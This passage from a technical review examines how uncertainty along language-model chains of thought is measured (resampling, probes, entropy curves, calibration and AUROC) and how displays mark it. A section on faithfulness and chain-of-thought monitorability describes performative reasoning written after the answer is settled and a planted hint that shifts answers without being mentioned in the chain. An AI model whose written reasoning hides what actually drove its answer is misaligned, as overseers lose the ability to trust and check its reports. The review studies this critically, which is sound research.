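Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point where the answer settles. They interrupted three open models (14 to 26 billion parameters) after every sentence and recorded the confidence of the answer each model then gave. They call the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next the commitment boundary. In chains by gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the chain for a Gemma model and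 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the problems. Sentences that hedged or rechecked were still frequent after the boundary but had little effect on the answer.

To test whether the later text mattered, they changed numbers in chains for AIME problems by up to five. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary instead and left the earlier text intact, the answer stayed the same in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%, so the later text mattered less than the earlier text but still affected the answer.

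These experiments don't show that every chain settles early. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model got right without reasoning, and a model interrupted partway can give an answer that doesn't yet reflect a plan that already determines the result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found gradual progress in two small Qwen models on school mathematics. Accuracy was 14% when researchers stopped the models after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% after the complete chain.

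A display should therefore not choose its colours based on words such as "wait". Suppose the model in the head-of-state example writes "2021", then adds, "Wait, let me double-check the year," and continues as before. If the curve for Queen Elizabeth stays at 95%, the hesitation had no effect, but a display that looks for doubtful language would still mark it. The same display would leave "The current year is 2021" unmarked because it expresses no doubt, even though that statement moved the curve by 36 points. It would also miss the bracketed remarks where the GSM8K chain turned to a wrong answer.

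A probe could mark the settling point without interrupting the model, but only imprecisely. On the competition problems used for training, Scalena and colleagues' probes fired exactly at that point in only 4% to 27% of chains, depending on the model. They usually fired later, but fired too early in 2% to 16% of chains.

*U-Space* (2026) uses activations to score several kinds of uncertainty at each token, including ambiguity. A display could use these scores to distinguish an ambiguous question from other sources of doubt. Adding the ambiguity direction to the activations during reasoning made the model lose confidence in the affected passage. One version of the scores shows only the proportion of each kind of uncertainty, not the total amount, and a reader could easily mistake a high proportion for a high total.

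### Measurements that don't rely on the text being honest

A chain is faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. The strongest reply to doubts about faithfulness is that resampling and probes don't depend on it. Resampling measures what the model does when it continues from a given text, and a probe measures activations. If a model writes a page of pointless deliberation, resampling should correctly give a flat curve there. The reply holds for claims about whether the answer was open or settled at a given point.

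The display doesn't show the reason for a change. When a curve or colour appears next to a sentence, readers naturally look for the explanation in that sentence. In the experiment with the professor's hint, resampling showed a gradual drift towards the hinted option, but the chain never mentioned the hint. The researchers could explain the drift because they had planted the hint themselves. An ordinary reader would see only plausible sentences and a rising curve, and might attribute the rise to the argument. If a product shows a summary instead of the raw chain, the reader doesn't even see the text that the model continued.

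The reply is weaker for probes, because their training labels often depend on the text, as when a second model extracts the intermediate answers, and their predictions may rely on visible features such as length. The comparison between Llama and Gemma supports this concern, since another model's activations predicted most of the outcome. A developer who claims that a probe reveals something hidden should at least compare it with a predictor that uses only the text.

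### How faithful are the chains of current models?

Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can read and change their activations. Sometimes the model has already settled on an answer while it writes the chain, and sometimes it is still working the answer out. How often each happens depends on the model and the task. On easy questions, Boppana and colleagues could use a probe to decode the answer early in the chain for the full DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters). For models distilled from it with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy stayed flat at first and rose only late in the chain. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion, accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half. Larger models may therefore write more performative text, produced after the answer is settled, on the same question because they need less reasoning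 to answer it. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B extend the evidence to large open models, but both date from 2025 and are no longer among the most capable models.

Outsiders depend largely on what developers publish about the leading commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some evaluations but use different methods, so their results are hard to compare. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in separate research but doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports.

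Asking a model whether its chain is faithful would not be a reliable test, because conversation alone can't distinguish a true report of an internal state from an invented one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researchers addressed this problem by inserting representations of known concepts into models' activations and asking the models about their internal states. The models could sometimes notice and name the concept.

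*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites an evaluation of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues, who found that a model's explanations of itself help to predict its behaviour. This is evidence against dismissing the written reasoning altogether, but it doesn't establish that each sentence of a chain corresponds to a step in the computation.

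## Whether the scores match how often the model is right

If a display shows "90%" next to a step, readers will expect about nine in ten such steps to be correct. A score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct items at every level, so that 60% of the items scored at 60% are correct. Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well a score ranks correct items above incorrect ones. Many studies of uncertainty along a chain report only discrimination, which can't show whether a percentage is accurate.

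### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the items into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct items, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · | share correct in b − average score in b |

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a display scores ten steps at 0.9, of which seven are correct, and ten steps at 0.6, of which six are correct. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10.

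The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on scoring multiple-choice answers, defines it as the chance that a random correct item gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1 and guessing has 0.5. The 13 correct and 7 incorrect steps in the example form 91 pairs. The correct step scores higher in 28 pairs, lower in 18 and the same in 45, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore (28 + 22.5)/91, or 0.55.

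Different scores for the same 20 steps show how far the two measures can diverge:

| What the display shows | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten steps and 0.6 for the other ten | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| The same, with 0.9 changed to 0.7 | 0 | 0.55 |
| The average success rate, 0.65, for every step | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 for every correct step and 0.50 for every incorrect one | 0.49 | 1 |

The display that shows 0.65 everywhere is perfectly calibrated and useless, because it gives the reader no reason to check one step rather than another. The last display would lead a reader to every mistake, but its numbers are badly wrong as percentages. (The ECE in that row treats each score as its own bin.)

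The ECE also depends on the bins. If eight of the ten steps scored at 0.6 were correct, instead of six, both groups would be off by 0.2, in opposite directions. Separate bins would give an ECE of 0.20, but a single wide bin would give zero because the errors cancel. A small sample can also make a well-calibrated score look poor. Even if 0.9 is exactly the right score, the share of correct steps in a group of ten will differ from it by 7 percentage points on average.

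### The step or the final answer

Any score next to a step, like the scores of process reward models, can refer to that step or to the final answer. Suppose a ten-step chain contains one mistake, which makes the final answer wrong. A score of 0.9 at every step matches the share of correct steps, but it overestimates the chance that the final answer is right by 90 percentage points.

Software can check a final answer against an answer key, but a person or another model has to judge each step. Researchers therefore often test step scores against whether the final answer is correct. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, did this because step labels were unavailable, and acknowledged that the final answer is a poor substitute for labels on early steps.

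### A warning light for rising uncertainty

Zhao tested a simple rule for spotting chains likely to end in a wrong answer. The model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one chain for each of 300 problems from GSM8K. After every step, the model completed the chain five times, and Zhao calculated the entropy of the five answers. Zhao calls a chain monotone if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

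A display could use this rule as a warning light that comes on for every chain where the entropy rises. In the pilot, it would have worked like this:

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 42 | 37 | 79 |
| Light off | 69 | 152 | 221 |

When the light is on, the answer is wrong slightly more than half the time. But the light stays off for 69 of the 111 wrong answers. When it is off, the answer is still wrong 31% of the time, compared with 37% overall.

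The paper's text describes the 42 chains as correct, which must be a mistake. An accuracy of 46.8% among the flagged chains means 37 were correct, and only that number fits the overall total of 189 correct answers. Using 37 also gives the AUROC of 0.591 that Zhao reports for the rule alone.

Zhao repeated the test on all of GSM8K, on the harder problems of MATH-500, and with a model from another family, Mistral-7B. These counts follow from the reported percentages:

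| Run | Chains flagged | Wrong among the flagged | Wrong among the unflagged | Share of wrong answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K pilot | 79 of 300 | 53% | 31% | 38% |
| Qwen, all of GSM8K | 421 of 1,319 | 18% | 7% | 56% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 365 of 500 | 70% | 36% | 84% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 181 of 300 | 62% | 28% | 77% |

In every run, flagged chains were wrong at least roughly twice as often as unflagged ones, so the rule has some predictive value. But the share of warnings that are correct varies a lot between datasets. On the full GSM8K set, more than four in five warnings were false alarms, while on MATH-500 most were justified.

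The pilot is hard to trust. Qwen got 63% of its 300 problems right, compared with about 90% in the full run, although the problems were a random sample from the same set. Chance alone would almost never produce a sample below 84%. Zhao doesn't explain the gap, but the prompt or the method of extracting answers may have differed, since Zhao mentions that using the wrong prompt format lowered accuracy to about 38%. The difference in accuracy between unflagged and flagged chains was 22 percentage points in the pilot and 11.5 in the full run. Three more runs of 300 problems gave differences of 5, 8 and 14 points, so the pilot probably overstates the effect on GSM8K.

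Zhao found that neither the total fall in entropy nor its value at the last step predicted correctness well, and concluded that the shape of the curve matters more than its size. But five answers give a very noisy estimate of entropy. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of giving one answer and a 20% chance of giving another at each of five steps. The estimated entropy will still rise at least once in about 90% of such chains. If all five answers agree at every step, it can't rise. The light may therefore come on mainly because the model was unsure for several steps, whether or not it became less sure. Comparing the rule with the average entropy over the chain would test this, but Zhao didn't include that average.

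One of the robustness checks is weaker than it looks for the same reason. Zhao raised the tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats and found the same results. But with five answers at each step, the smallest possible rise is 0.105 nats, from a 3–1–1 split to a 2–2–1 split, so a tolerance below that can't make a difference when every completion contains an answer.

Running the whole question again was at least as good as the entropy rule for choosing which answers to trust. Zhao ranked the pilot problems by how well three fresh chains agreed and kept the top 221. Of their majority answers, 70.6% were correct, compared with 68.8% for the monotone chains. The three chains took 831 tokens per problem, against an estimated 1,500 for the entropy rule. The entropy curve could in principle point to a place in the reasoning, which agreement between whole chains can't do. But apart from one illustrated example,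 Zhao didn't check whether the step where entropy rises contains a mistake.

### Does calibration get worse along the chain?

Zhao also reports that confidence based on token probabilities becomes less well calibrated as a chain goes on. The ECE rises from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth, without falling at any step. The rank correlation between step number and ECE should therefore be almost 1, but the paper reports 0.27. The reported significance level fits ten values better than eight, so the calculation may have included later steps that very few chains reached.

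Even if the rise is real, it probably says little about token probabilities. The software took the average log-probability of the tokens in a step, ℓ, and turned it into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ℓ + 1.5)))

The model is nearly certain of most tokens, so ℓ is close to zero and the confidence is close to 0.82, whatever the model has written. All 300 first steps scored between 0.802 and 0.818. When every chain gets nearly the same score, the ECE is the gap between that score and the model's accuracy, here about 0.81 − 0.63 = 0.18.

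The later values have a similar explanation. Only long chains have an eighth step, and the model probably writes long chains for harder problems. If confidence stays near 0.81, an ECE of 0.312 means that about half of these chains ended correctly. The paper's tables give different counts of these chains, 25 and 42, but both are small. The "worsening calibration" may therefore show only that the model failed more often on problems that took more steps.

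The 1.5 in the formula is arbitrary. Without it, the same log-probabilities give confidences between 0.475 and 0.500, and the ECE falls to 0.133. The ranking of the chains is identical, and the ECE improved only because an average confidence of 0.49 is closer to the accuracy of 0.63 than 0.81 is. A third formula gave every chain at least 0.99. An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the overall accuracy, so here it should be at least 0.36. Zhao reports 0.265, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

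### Profiles of a whole chain

Other researchers look at more features of the curve than whether it rises. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* uses three measures of uncertainty at every token. The first is entropy, and the second is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the written token, which is highest when p is 0.5. The third estimates how much the probability would change if the model's parameters were slightly different, and a high value suggests that the training data gave the model little guidance. The paper applies each measure to both the next token and the model's eventual answer, which gives six curves.

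The software then reduces each curve to five numbers: its average over the first quarter of the chain, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how closely the line fits. The resulting 30 numbers are the uncertainty trace profile. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from this profile whether the final answer was correct. They used a separate classifier for each combination of model and dataset. The datasets were GSM8K and ProntoQA, a collection of small logic puzzles:

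| Model | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The profiles ranked chains fairly well on school mathematics, but on the logic puzzles their rankings were close to guessing for two of the five models. Many of the 30 numbers may also be unnecessary. For the model with the best result, the five from the next-token entropy curve gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.81 for all 30.

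On GSM8K, the profiles for one model reached an AUROC of 0.80 by the 300th token, so a display could warn the reader while the model is still writing. That display would have to leave out the curves for the eventual answer, because the software can't calculate them until the model has answered.

A logistic regression produces a probability for every chain, so the researchers could have measured its calibration, but they reported only the AUROC. They also didn't test any classifier on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. The probes of Zhang and colleagues kept much of their ranking ability on new datasets, but their percentages became badly wrong, and the same could happen to these classifiers.

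The profiles don't give readers a simple rule for interpreting a curve either. The paper's abstract associates a steeper, less linear fall in uncertainty with correct chains, but its discussion section describes a steeper, more linear fall as a sign of an incorrect chain. The detailed results mostly support the abstract on steepness, since uncertainty usually fell less in incorrect chains. They show no consistent pattern for linearity. The fall was closer to a straight line in correct chains for Llama 3.1, but in incorrect chains for the models trained to reason.

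One pair of chains shows how hard it is to find a mistake on such a curve. Qwen 3 had to say how much more likely one outcome of rolling a die was than another. In both chains it correctly calculated the chances as 50% and 25%, and considered both the difference and the ratio. It chose the difference in one chain and correctly answered 25%, but chose the ratio in the other and answered 200%. When it chose the ratio, the uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times its average over the surrounding 200 tokens. But the curve also had many earlier peaks, and the highest were at boundaries in the text, such as the heading before the final answer. Someone looking for the mistake would have had to check several harmless places first.

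### How strongly the model favours its answer

Yu and colleagues' STEP method follows the model's preference for its answer instead of its uncertainty about the next word. It works on multiple-choice questions. After each step, the software adds the words "Final Answer:" and reads the probabilities of the options, without letting the model write anything more. It records q_i, the probability at step i of the option that the model eventually chose. The score for the chain is a weighted average over its T steps:

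score = Σ_i w_i q_i / Σ_i w_i, with w_i = exp(β · i/T)

A positive β gives later steps more weight. For three steps with probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95, the plain average is 0.65 and the weighted average with β = 5 is 0.88.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge, common sense, reading comprehension and school science. Depending on the dataset, the weighted score had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.82 to 0.92 for Llama-3-8B. Token entropy over the output had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.59 for Qwen and at most 0.54 for Llama. Outside mathematics, the model's changing preference between answers was much more informative than its uncertainty about words. A plain average also scored high, which fits the suspicion that Zhao's rule works partly by detecting chains where the model was unsure throughout, although the two studies used different tasks.

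A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when mistakes are rare. Qwen got 90% of the reading questions right, and the AUROC there was 0.84. Yu and colleagues also found that 47% of flagged answers would be wrong, averaged over stricter and looser warning thresholds. This is far better than the 10% that random flags would achieve, but about half the warnings would still concern correct answers.

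Yu and colleagues do not report a calibration error for the scores, which look like probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1. On MMLU, the plain average and the weighted score ranked Llama's answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.821 and 0.823, but they can give the same chain scores as different as 0.65 and 0.88, as in the example. A designer who wanted to display one of them as the chance of being right would have no evidence for choosing between them. The method also requires the model's final choice, so it can only score a finished chain.

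### The point where the answer settles

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied longer chains and answers that weren't limited to a few options. They interrupted the model every 128 tokens, had it write an answer, and averaged the entropy over that answer's tokens. They describe a typical chain as starting in an uncertain phase with high entropy, then dropping abruptly into a confident phase.

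The average curve exaggerates how sudden the change is, because the researchers lined up the chains at the point where each one's entropy fell most steeply before averaging them. This produces a sharp drop in the average even if most of the individual curves drift downwards with small random jumps. The researchers also present individual chains as evidence that the drops are real.

On 100 questions from several subjects, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers were correct less than 20% of the time before the drop and more than 60% of the time after it. The drop is therefore a useful guide to whether an early answer is worth considering. It doesn't justify showing an answer given after it as nearly certain, since up to four in ten of those answers could still be wrong.

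The timing of the drop is also modestly informative. Across three models, the drop came 30% to 34% of the way through chains for easy problems and 52% to 56% of the way through for hard ones. Later drops went with more mistakes, and the correlation between the drop's timing and a correct final answer was between −0.26 and −0.45. Difficulty could explain much of this, because models take longer to settle on an answer to hard problems and get more of them wrong.

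To detect the drop as it happens, Xu and colleagues keep a running total:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + ln( f₁(H_i) / f₀(H_i) ))

H_i is the latest entropy, and f₁ and f₀ describe how common that value is in the confident and uncertain phases, respectively. A reading three times as common in the confident phase as in the uncertain phase adds 1.1 to the total, so a hundred such readings add 110. Because the total keeps growing when a model goes on writing after it has settled, it measures the evidence for a change of phase and isn't a probability that the answer is right.

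The final total did tend to be higher for correct chains than for incorrect ones. When Xu and colleagues used it to weight the votes of 64 chains per problem, one model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME competition rose by 3.33 percentage points compared with an unweighted vote. The competition has only 30 problems, so this gain is one more problem solved.

### Confident numbers in wrong answers

A calculation might seem the easiest place to use next-word uncertainty, because there are few ways to write a number. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *From Meta-Thought to Execution*, tested this on mathematics problems. They looked at the numbers in a chain that don't appear in the question, which the model has presumably calculated, and found the one with the highest entropy, H_max. Their confidence score for the chain is

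c = exp(−H_max)

A score above 0.5 means that no calculated number had an entropy above 0.69 nats, the uncertainty of a coin flip. After standard training, 24% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong chains and 20% of its correct ones scored above 0.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 12% and 13%. If 80% of Llama's chains were correct overall, 77% of those scoring above 0.5 would be correct, so a reader who saw that the model was confident of every calculation should have become slightly less confident in its answer.

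Training that rewards confidence in correct chains and penalizes it in wrong ones made the score more useful. After this training, still only 32% of Llama's correct chains scored above 0.5, compared with 15% of its wrong ones.

The test also doesn't show how often a confidently written number was itself wrong, because Wang and Zhang labelled whole chains by their final answers. A chain can fail because the model chose the wrong operation and then carried it out correctly. Their score also ignores any result that matches a number in the question, such as the 5 in "12 − 7 = 5" if the question mentions five apples.

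### Which scores a display can show as percentages

Several of these scores can rank finished chains of the kind researchers tested them on. STEP had the highest AUROCs, on multiple-choice questions, and trace profiles worked reasonably well on school mathematics. The number of times the entropy rises is a cruder score than either. Zhao's counts give it an AUROC of about 0.65 on GSM8K and 0.72 on MATH-500. Confidence in calculated numbers doesn't rank chains usefully without special training.

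A developer can turn a ranking into percentages by trying it on problems with known answers and replacing each score with the share of answers that were correct. The result may not hold for other problems, as Zhao's data show:

| Times the entropy rose | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 64% |
| 1 | 86% | 43% |
| 2 | 72% | 24% |
| 3 or more | 64% | 10% |

If a display used the GSM8K percentages for the MATH-500 chains, its calibration error would be 0.42, but it would still rank the chains in the same order. A reader could therefore sensibly check the chains with the most rises first, but couldn't rely on the percentages beside them.

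The estimates best suited to being shown as percentages are those that developers have trained for that purpose and tested with the same model on the same kind of problem. Finlay and colleagues' second estimate and Zhang and colleagues' probe did fairly well under those conditions, but both apply to answers rather than individual steps. A percentage for a step must be tested separately against step labels. None of the five studies that provided the main evidence here ran such a test. Liu and colleagues did, and their scores were poorly calibrated.

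Answer shares from resampling are different because they are percentages of something the software has counted. In the head-of-state example, "59% of continuations end with Queen Elizabeth" accurately describes the model, even though the answer is wrong. A display can show that number if it labels what was counted and gives an accurate margin of error, which the 90% intervals in *Forking Fast* did not provide.

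Readers need the most help with long chains, but the evidence on these is the thinnest. Zhao's GSM8K chains averaged 235 tokens, those in STEP usually had fewer than ten steps, and the trace profiles came from chains with an initial limit of 2,048 tokens. Xu and colleagues tested their detector on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with chains averaging between 6,000 and 23,000 tokens depending on the model and the test. But they used it mainly to decide when to stop a chain and how to weight votes, so their results don't establish what percentage a reader should see.

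## How uncertainty is drawn on a chain of thought

To display the scores for each part of a chain of thought, a developer has to make five choices: which quantity to show, how much text each mark covers, how high a score must be for the text to be marked, what the mark looks like, and which details stay hidden until the reader asks for them. Each choice can change which part of the chain a reader checks first, even though the model and its text stay the same.

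### Moving the threshold

A display could mark three places in the head-of-state chain. The table applies several thresholds to token entropy and to the change, in percentage points, in Queen Elizabeth's share when the model writes the token.

| Rule | "2021" | "so" | "Queen Elizabeth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy above 1.0 nats | – | Marked | – |
| Entropy above 0.6 nats | Marked | Marked | – |
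| Entropy above 0.1 nats | Marked | Marked | Marked |
| Answer moves by more than 50 points | – | – | – |
| Answer moves by more than 10 points | Marked | – | – |
| Answer moves by more than 3 points | Marked | – | Marked |

Any entropy threshold low enough to mark the year also marks "so", which has higher entropy. Lowering the threshold only adds marks, so a designer who wants to mark only the year has to use a measure other than entropy.

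Marks that cover more text show less precisely where the uncertainty is. If the display colours whole sentences, for example, "The current year is 2021, so the head of state is Queen Elizabeth" gets one colour, and the reader can't tell which part of it is in doubt.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight whatever seemed uncertain in texts written by a language model. The participants highlighted words, sentences and whole passages, but also relations between sentences. One noticed that a text described something as observed in 1054 and then as first detected in 1968. A display that colours each token or sentence separately can't show that two of them conflict.

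### What providers let a display show

The choice of quantity also depends on what the model's provider makes available. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, used the providers' documentation to list how seven of them exposed reasoning in March 2026:

| Provider and example model | Interface for developers | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Summary | Summary |
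| Google, Gemini 3 | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Raw reasoning | Summary |
| xAI, Grok 3 and 4 | None | Summary |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning |
| Qwen, Qwen3 and 3.5 | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning |
| Mistral, Magistral | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning |

The Anthropic entry needs checking because Chen and colleagues count reasoning as raw if the developer interface returns it in its own field, and a field called "thinking" could still contain a summary. Providers can also change their policy with each new model, so a developer should read the current documentation before designing a display.

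The list doesn't cover token probabilities, which are often harder to get than the text. *Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for mapping reasoning, excludes GPT-4 and Gemini because outsiders can't compute the probability these models assign to a given answer.

Most of the measures can't be used when a provider returns only a summary of the reasoning. Even if the provider returned token probabilities for the summary, they would measure uncertainty in its wording, not in the original reasoning. Resampling is also impossible because it starts from the original chain. Even when the raw reasoning is available, resampling requires a provider that lets developers submit a partial chain.

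A developer who has only a summary of the chain of thought can still ask another model to check the steps. Chen and colleagues say that their checker can work on a summary with dozens of steps, though in less detail. To use the full range of measures, a developer needs a model they can run themselves. Every display below that uses token probabilities was built on an open model.

### Coloured words

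The most direct display colours each token by its score and lists the most likely alternatives when the reader moves the pointer over it. The list can show whether the uncertainty is about content or only wording. For example, the list for "2021" might include "2024" at 40%, which is a different date, while the list for "so" might include "thus" and "hence", which mean the same thing. Only the choice of year could matter here, but a reader who checks only the darkest words in an entropy display may never open that list, because the year may not be among them.

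LogitScope, software by Ahmed and colleagues, can supply the numbers for such a display by giving access to the full probability distribution at every token. The published example is a scatter plot that places each token by its entropy and varentropy. Confident predictions are at the bottom left, and choices between several distinct options are at the top right. The plot shows how many tokens are uncertain but not their order, so a reader can't tell where in the text they occur.

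This example uses the preamble of the US Declaration of Independence, processed by a model with 135 million parameters. When Ahmed and colleagues reversed the order of the words, the average entropy rose from 1.70 to 6.33 and the average token probability fell from 55% to 9%. The scores therefore change sharply when text is scrambled. Finding one false statement in fluent reasoning is much harder, and this example doesn't test it.

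A colour scale can mislead even if the numbers are right. If the software gives the palest colour to the lowest score in each chain and the darkest to the highest, a chain with step scores between 0.97 and 0.99 can look the same as one with scores between 0.20 and 0.99. A fixed scale with a legend prevents this.

Designers also have to choose between probabilities and their logarithms. If the colour changes evenly with log-probability, the difference between 1% and 0.1% takes up about four times as much of the scale as the difference between 90% and 50%. Sorting the scores into "low", "medium" and "high" hides how far apart they are. If "high" starts at 0.70, scores of 0.69 and 0.71 get different labels, while 0.71 and 0.99 get the same one.

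### Steps as a graph

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) draws each step as a circle, with arrows between the steps. The confidence in a step is the average log-probability of its tokens, and the display can show it through the size of the circle or the thickness of its border. The colour shows whether the step is a premise, an inference or a conclusion. Clicking a circle opens the step's full text and score.

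On the head-of-state chain, this score would highlight the wrong step. Suppose "The current year is 2021" is one step and "So the head of state is Queen Elizabeth" is the next. Count each word as one token, and the full name as one token too, and give all the other words a probability of 0.99. The first step then scores −0.11 and the second −0.17. The display would draw attention to the second step, mostly because the model could have written "thus" or "hence" instead of "So".

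Readers may also see more structure in the graph than it contains. For an ordinary chain, Vis-CoT links each step only to the next, so the arrows show the order of the steps but not which earlier steps a conclusion relies on. The distance between two circles also has no meaning, because a layout algorithm positions them to make the graph readable.

Pather and colleagues recruited 24 people with a background in computing or a related field. They compared Vis-CoT, which lets users delete steps and add their own, with a plain version in which users could only accept the answer or request a new one. Accuracy on school mathematics was 92% with Vis-CoT and 75% with the plain version. On planning tasks, it was 92% with Vis-CoT and 68% with the plain version. Users' trust was 4.6 out of 5 with Vis-CoT and 2.8 with the plain version.

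These results concern editing and give little evidence about the confidence marks. In the paper's example, the model adds the farmer's two legs to the number of legs on a farm, and the user deletes that step. A user can spot this mistake without a confidence score. The paper doesn't report group sizes or significance tests, and it cites a paper on audio-visual events for a finding about language models. The results therefore need independent confirmation.

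### A timeline with detected errors

Chen and colleagues' system, ReasonDiag, places the steps of a chain of thought along a horizontal line and marks suspected errors in red. Red arcs above the line connect each error to the later steps that rely on it. In a second view, a step that looks correct but depends on an error is green with a red outline.

A checker produces the red marks without using the model's probabilities. It first splits the chain into sentences and has a language model pick out those that make a checkable claim. It then searches the web for evidence on factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from the steps before it.

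The software marks a step red if the checker finds it false, if the search finds no sources or conflicting ones, or if the step is a conclusion that relies on an unstated assumption. A true statement about an obscure subject could therefore turn red.

ReasonDiag marks uncertainty separately, in grey. A language model reads the chain and labels some sentences as expressing uncertainty, so these marks don't come from a measurement either. Grey arcs link the labelled sentences back to the steps they refer to. In the head-of-state chain, "The current year is 2021" would get no grey mark because it expresses no doubt, although the fact check might turn it red.

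Chen and colleagues tested the checker on 13 chains with 1,171 checkable sentences. Averaged over the chains, it found 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. When they asked GPT-5 whether each sentence contained an error, it found 66% of the wrong sentences, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. They prefer the checker, which misses fewer errors, because a reader can dismiss a false alarm by checking one step, whereas a missed error may be anywhere in the chain.

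Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on a mathematics problem and a question that required several facts. They had to judge whether the reasoning was correct, find the errors and explain them. On average, they rated the tool's help in locating errors at 6.25 out of 7, and the clarity of the red arcs at 5.44. The paper concludes that the tool works better than reading plain text, but nobody in the study used plain text alone. The results are also ratings rather than counts of the errors people found.

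### A map of the possible answers

Zhou and colleagues draw a chain as a path between the possible answers to a multiple-choice question. At each step, the software calculates the perplexity of every answer option given the text so far. The lower the perplexity, the closer the chain is to that answer. The software scales the distances at each step so that they add up to one.

An algorithm called t-SNE then places the steps on a flat map, keeping similar ones close together where possible, and adds a landmark for each answer. The software blurs the points into regions that are darker where there are more steps. It draws separate maps for chains that ended correctly and incorrectly, and for each fifth of the reasoning.

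Flattening the data this way creates differences in distance that weren't there before. Before the projection, the landmarks for the five answers are all equally far apart. On a flat surface, at most three points can be equally far apart, so some answers end up closer together than others. A reader might conclude that the model tends to confuse two neighbouring answers, even though the data contain no evidence of this.

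The results may contain an example of such a distortion. From the maps, Zhou and colleagues infer that incorrect chains usually reach their answer after 20% to 40% of the steps, and correct ones only in the last fifth. They also checked, without using the map, how often the closest answer at each step matched the closest answer at the end. The two matched less often in incorrect chains, but they should have matched more often if those chains really settled earlier.

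Their numerical measure of uncertainty is also problematic because it is the entropy of the distances instead of the probabilities. Suppose each option is a single token, and the model gives four options about 25% each and the fifth 0.1%. The distance to the fifth option is so much larger than the others that the measure is only 0.10 nats. If the model instead gives one option 99.6% and the others 0.1% each, the measure is 1.39 nats, so the model appears more uncertain even though it has practically decided.

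Zhou and colleagues used the maps to compare models and reasoning methods, with 50 problems for each comparison. To combine the problems on one map, the software reorders each problem's options so that the correct answer is always in the same position. This requires an answer key, which a person reading one chain usually doesn't have. The running example wouldn't need a map, since a single line between the two monarchs' names could show which one the model favoured.

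### Curves along the text

The share of resampled continuations that end in each answer can be plotted on a line graph, with position in the text on the horizontal axis and one curve per answer. Each curve is labelled with its answer, so the reader can see, for example, that the model is uncertain between Queen Elizabeth and King Charles.

A curve without error bars looks more precise than it is. Suppose a tool runs 20 continuations from each position in the head-of-state chain, and Queen Elizabeth is the answer in 12 of the 20 from the position before the year and 19 of the 20 from the position after it. The 95% intervals for these shares are 39–78% and 76–99%, which overlap slightly even though this is the largest change in the chain. With 200 continuations per position and shares of 59% and 95%, the intervals would narrow to 52–66% and 91–97%.

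Smoothing makes the curve easier to read but can hide a fork. If the software averages each point over five positions, the 36-point jump becomes five rises of about 7 points each, and a rule that marks changes of more than 10 points would miss it. The method in *Forking Fast* avoids this by averaging only between the breaks it detects. Drawing straight lines between measured points causes a similar problem. If the tool resamples at every fourth token, the jump looks like a steady rise over four tokens, and the reader can't tell which token caused it.

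### A ranked list of passages

Mei and colleagues' U-Lens works on finished answers, but the same kind of display could be used for chains of thought. It highlights doubtful passages in the text and lists them in a side panel, most doubtful first. Readers can move a threshold to lengthen or shorten the list. Selecting a passage opens a card that explains what may be wrong and suggests how to check it, for example with a web search.

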